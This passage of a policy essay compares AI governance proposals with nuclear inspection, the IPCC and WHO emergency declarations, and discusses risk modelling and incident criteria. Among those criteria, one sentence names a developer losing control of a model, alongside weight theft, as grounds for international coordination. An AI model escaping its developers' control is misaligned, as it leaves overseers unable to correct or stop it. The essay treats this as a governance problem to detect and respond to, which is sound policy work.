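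The threshold would also have to keep falling. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg because the physics of a bomb does not change, whereas better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and running a stolen model takes far fewer of them than training one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes safeguards on chips, notes that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could use that difference to spot training, but the paper expresses uncertainty about how hard it would be to monitor the use of finished models.

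In a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, doubted that anyone could govern what happens in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred to seek minimum guarantees from leading companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, he said that international agencies work best when members have agreed on a clear objective. Civil aviation has one, since every country wants planes to land safely abroad, but AI does not, because some governments mainly want to limit the dangers and others mainly want access.

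Grossi's experience supports giving the head of such an agency freedom to act. He went to Ukraine in 2022 to protect its nuclear plants without first asking the IAEA's Board, and said that if he had asked, "I would be still waiting for an approval". The same freedom can also lengthen a delay, as it did when Mohamed ElBaradei avoided using the word "non-compliance" about Iran.

As with nuclear inspections, even a capable AI inspectorate would probably be better at checking suspicions than at finding secret projects, and the great powers would decide how to respond to its findings. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends rules that stop powerful countries from shielding themselves and their allies. The nearest precedent is the snapback of sanctions on Iran, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, but those members had accepted that rule for Iran, not for themselves.

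### An IPCC for AI

Ho and colleagues also considered a Commission on Frontier AI, which would gather experts to agree on the technology's opportunities and risks. They thought the goal worthwhile but doubted that a large intergovernmental body could achieve it. The IPCC's latest report on climate science had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on advanced AI was much thinner, so politicians would find it easier to influence the conclusions. Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

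Governments have since built roughly that with the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading conference of AI researchers adapt the IPCC's method instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites advice to publish several complementary reports with different contributors and to involve policymakers as the IPCC does. The climate record suggests a compromise in which independent scientists report often and governments formally approve only a short list of findings every few years.

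Experts also lack an agreed way to calculate the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and risk. The EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods to model severe risks, but the paper found no consensus on what those methods are.

Engineers have calculated such risks for nuclear reactors since 1975. They break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the chance of each, and combine the results. The method works when engineers can list most of the failures in advance. An AI model has too many uses for such a list, and a person misusing it can change tactics.

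Suppose that an attack with AI's help requires five steps, and experts put the chance of success at each step between 10% and 50%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is between 0.001% and about 3%, a range of more than 3,000-fold. A government that follows the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 1% could use this evidence to justify either acting or waiting. The steps may also not be independent. Two steps that each have a 10% chance of success have a 1% chance of both succeeding if they are independent, but an 8% chance if anyone who completes the first has an 80% chance of completing the second.

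Jackson and colleagues compare two methods for handling such problems. One builds detailed scenarios and estimates each one. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the chance of one event depends on others, which let analysts update their estimates as evidence arrives. They recommend neither method over the other, and they call for independent evaluation and for institutions that keep the models up to date.

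Climate scientists in 1990 had a model whose predictions could later be checked against measured temperatures. An IPCC for AI would start without such a model, so it could say which dangers deserve attention but could not give governments reliable probabilities for them. It might be more useful in its early years if it published forecasts precise enough to check, such as which abilities AI models will reach within a year.

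### An emergency declaration for AI

No international organization can declare an AI emergency the way the WHO can declare a health emergency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as one model. The conference is a Beijing-based organization that favours a UN-centred system. Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response.

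The first step in their procedure is to determine whether AI caused the incident. Three kinds of event then lead directly to international coordination, even if nobody has been hurt: a model gives help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, somebody extracts a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, under which a single case of smallpox requires a report. For other incidents, the decision takes related cases into account and depends on how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can undo it. A near miss can still lead to an alert.

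Of the ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for gradual harm. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, some 500,000 people, show signs that may point to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting this as an emergency would make the emergency permanent, but otherwise nobody would raise an alarm. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud. With a tolerance of one-fifth, for example, the alarm would sound if the figure passed 600,000 while the number of users stayed the same.

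They also criticize existing laws for applying only after harm has occurred. Under California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have made copies, and it is too late for a warning to be useful.

The test was small, and the people who designed the criteria also ran it. They chose ten notable incidents, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms, which could be a serious problem. The World Internet Conference reports that a database of AI incidents grew from about 400 entries in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, although some of the growth probably reflects wider reporting. If AI incidents became emergencies at the WHO's rate of about one for every 500 outbreaks, the 2024 figure would mean about 16 AI emergencies in a year, and governments would soon stop paying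 attention.

The WHO's record suggests that a faster declaration would help only if somebody could respond to it. For AI, the responder may have to be a national agency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies quickly notify a government agency through 24-hour emergency lines, and that the agency coordinate containment. A national regulator can give orders to a company in its own country, which no international official can do. But most countries have no leading AI company to regulate, and an international alarm would matter most to them.

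### How far a few cases can support a forecast

The past cases are too few, and too different from AI, to reliably predict the next delay. The eight WHO emergencies with a measurable decision lag had lags of 12 to 350 days. If the next alarm were another outbreak of the same general kind, its lag would be equally likely to take any of nine places in a ranking with those eight. Two of the nine places are the shortest and the longest, so the chance of a lag outside the range is about 22%. An AI alarm would come from a different process, so the true uncertainty is larger.

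The figures on agreements are also weak evidence. Binding rules followed four of the seven disasters and discoveries compared earlier, from Three Mile Island to COVID-19. Even if those seven had been a random sample, which they were not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%.

Researchers covered in Hatz's review acknowledge similar limits. There was only one early nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy. Hatz replies to critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It gives people a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows them how earlier plans failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to treat it as a forecast. The review also covers only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it probably underrepresents researchers who think there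 are none to draw.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Iraq showed that inspectors can visit a site regularly and miss a weapons programme next door, so access to a company's declared models would not necessarily reveal undeclared ones. The Montreal Protocol showed that rivals in an industry can accept costly limits while scientists still dispute part of the evidence. These lessons apply to AI wherever the same conditions hold.

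Forecasts about AI will improve mainly as AI incidents accumulate. Each incident can show how long detection, decision and response took, but only if somebody records when the company knew, when it told a government and when anyone acted. The Medicare breach is one of the few incidents with most of those dates on record.
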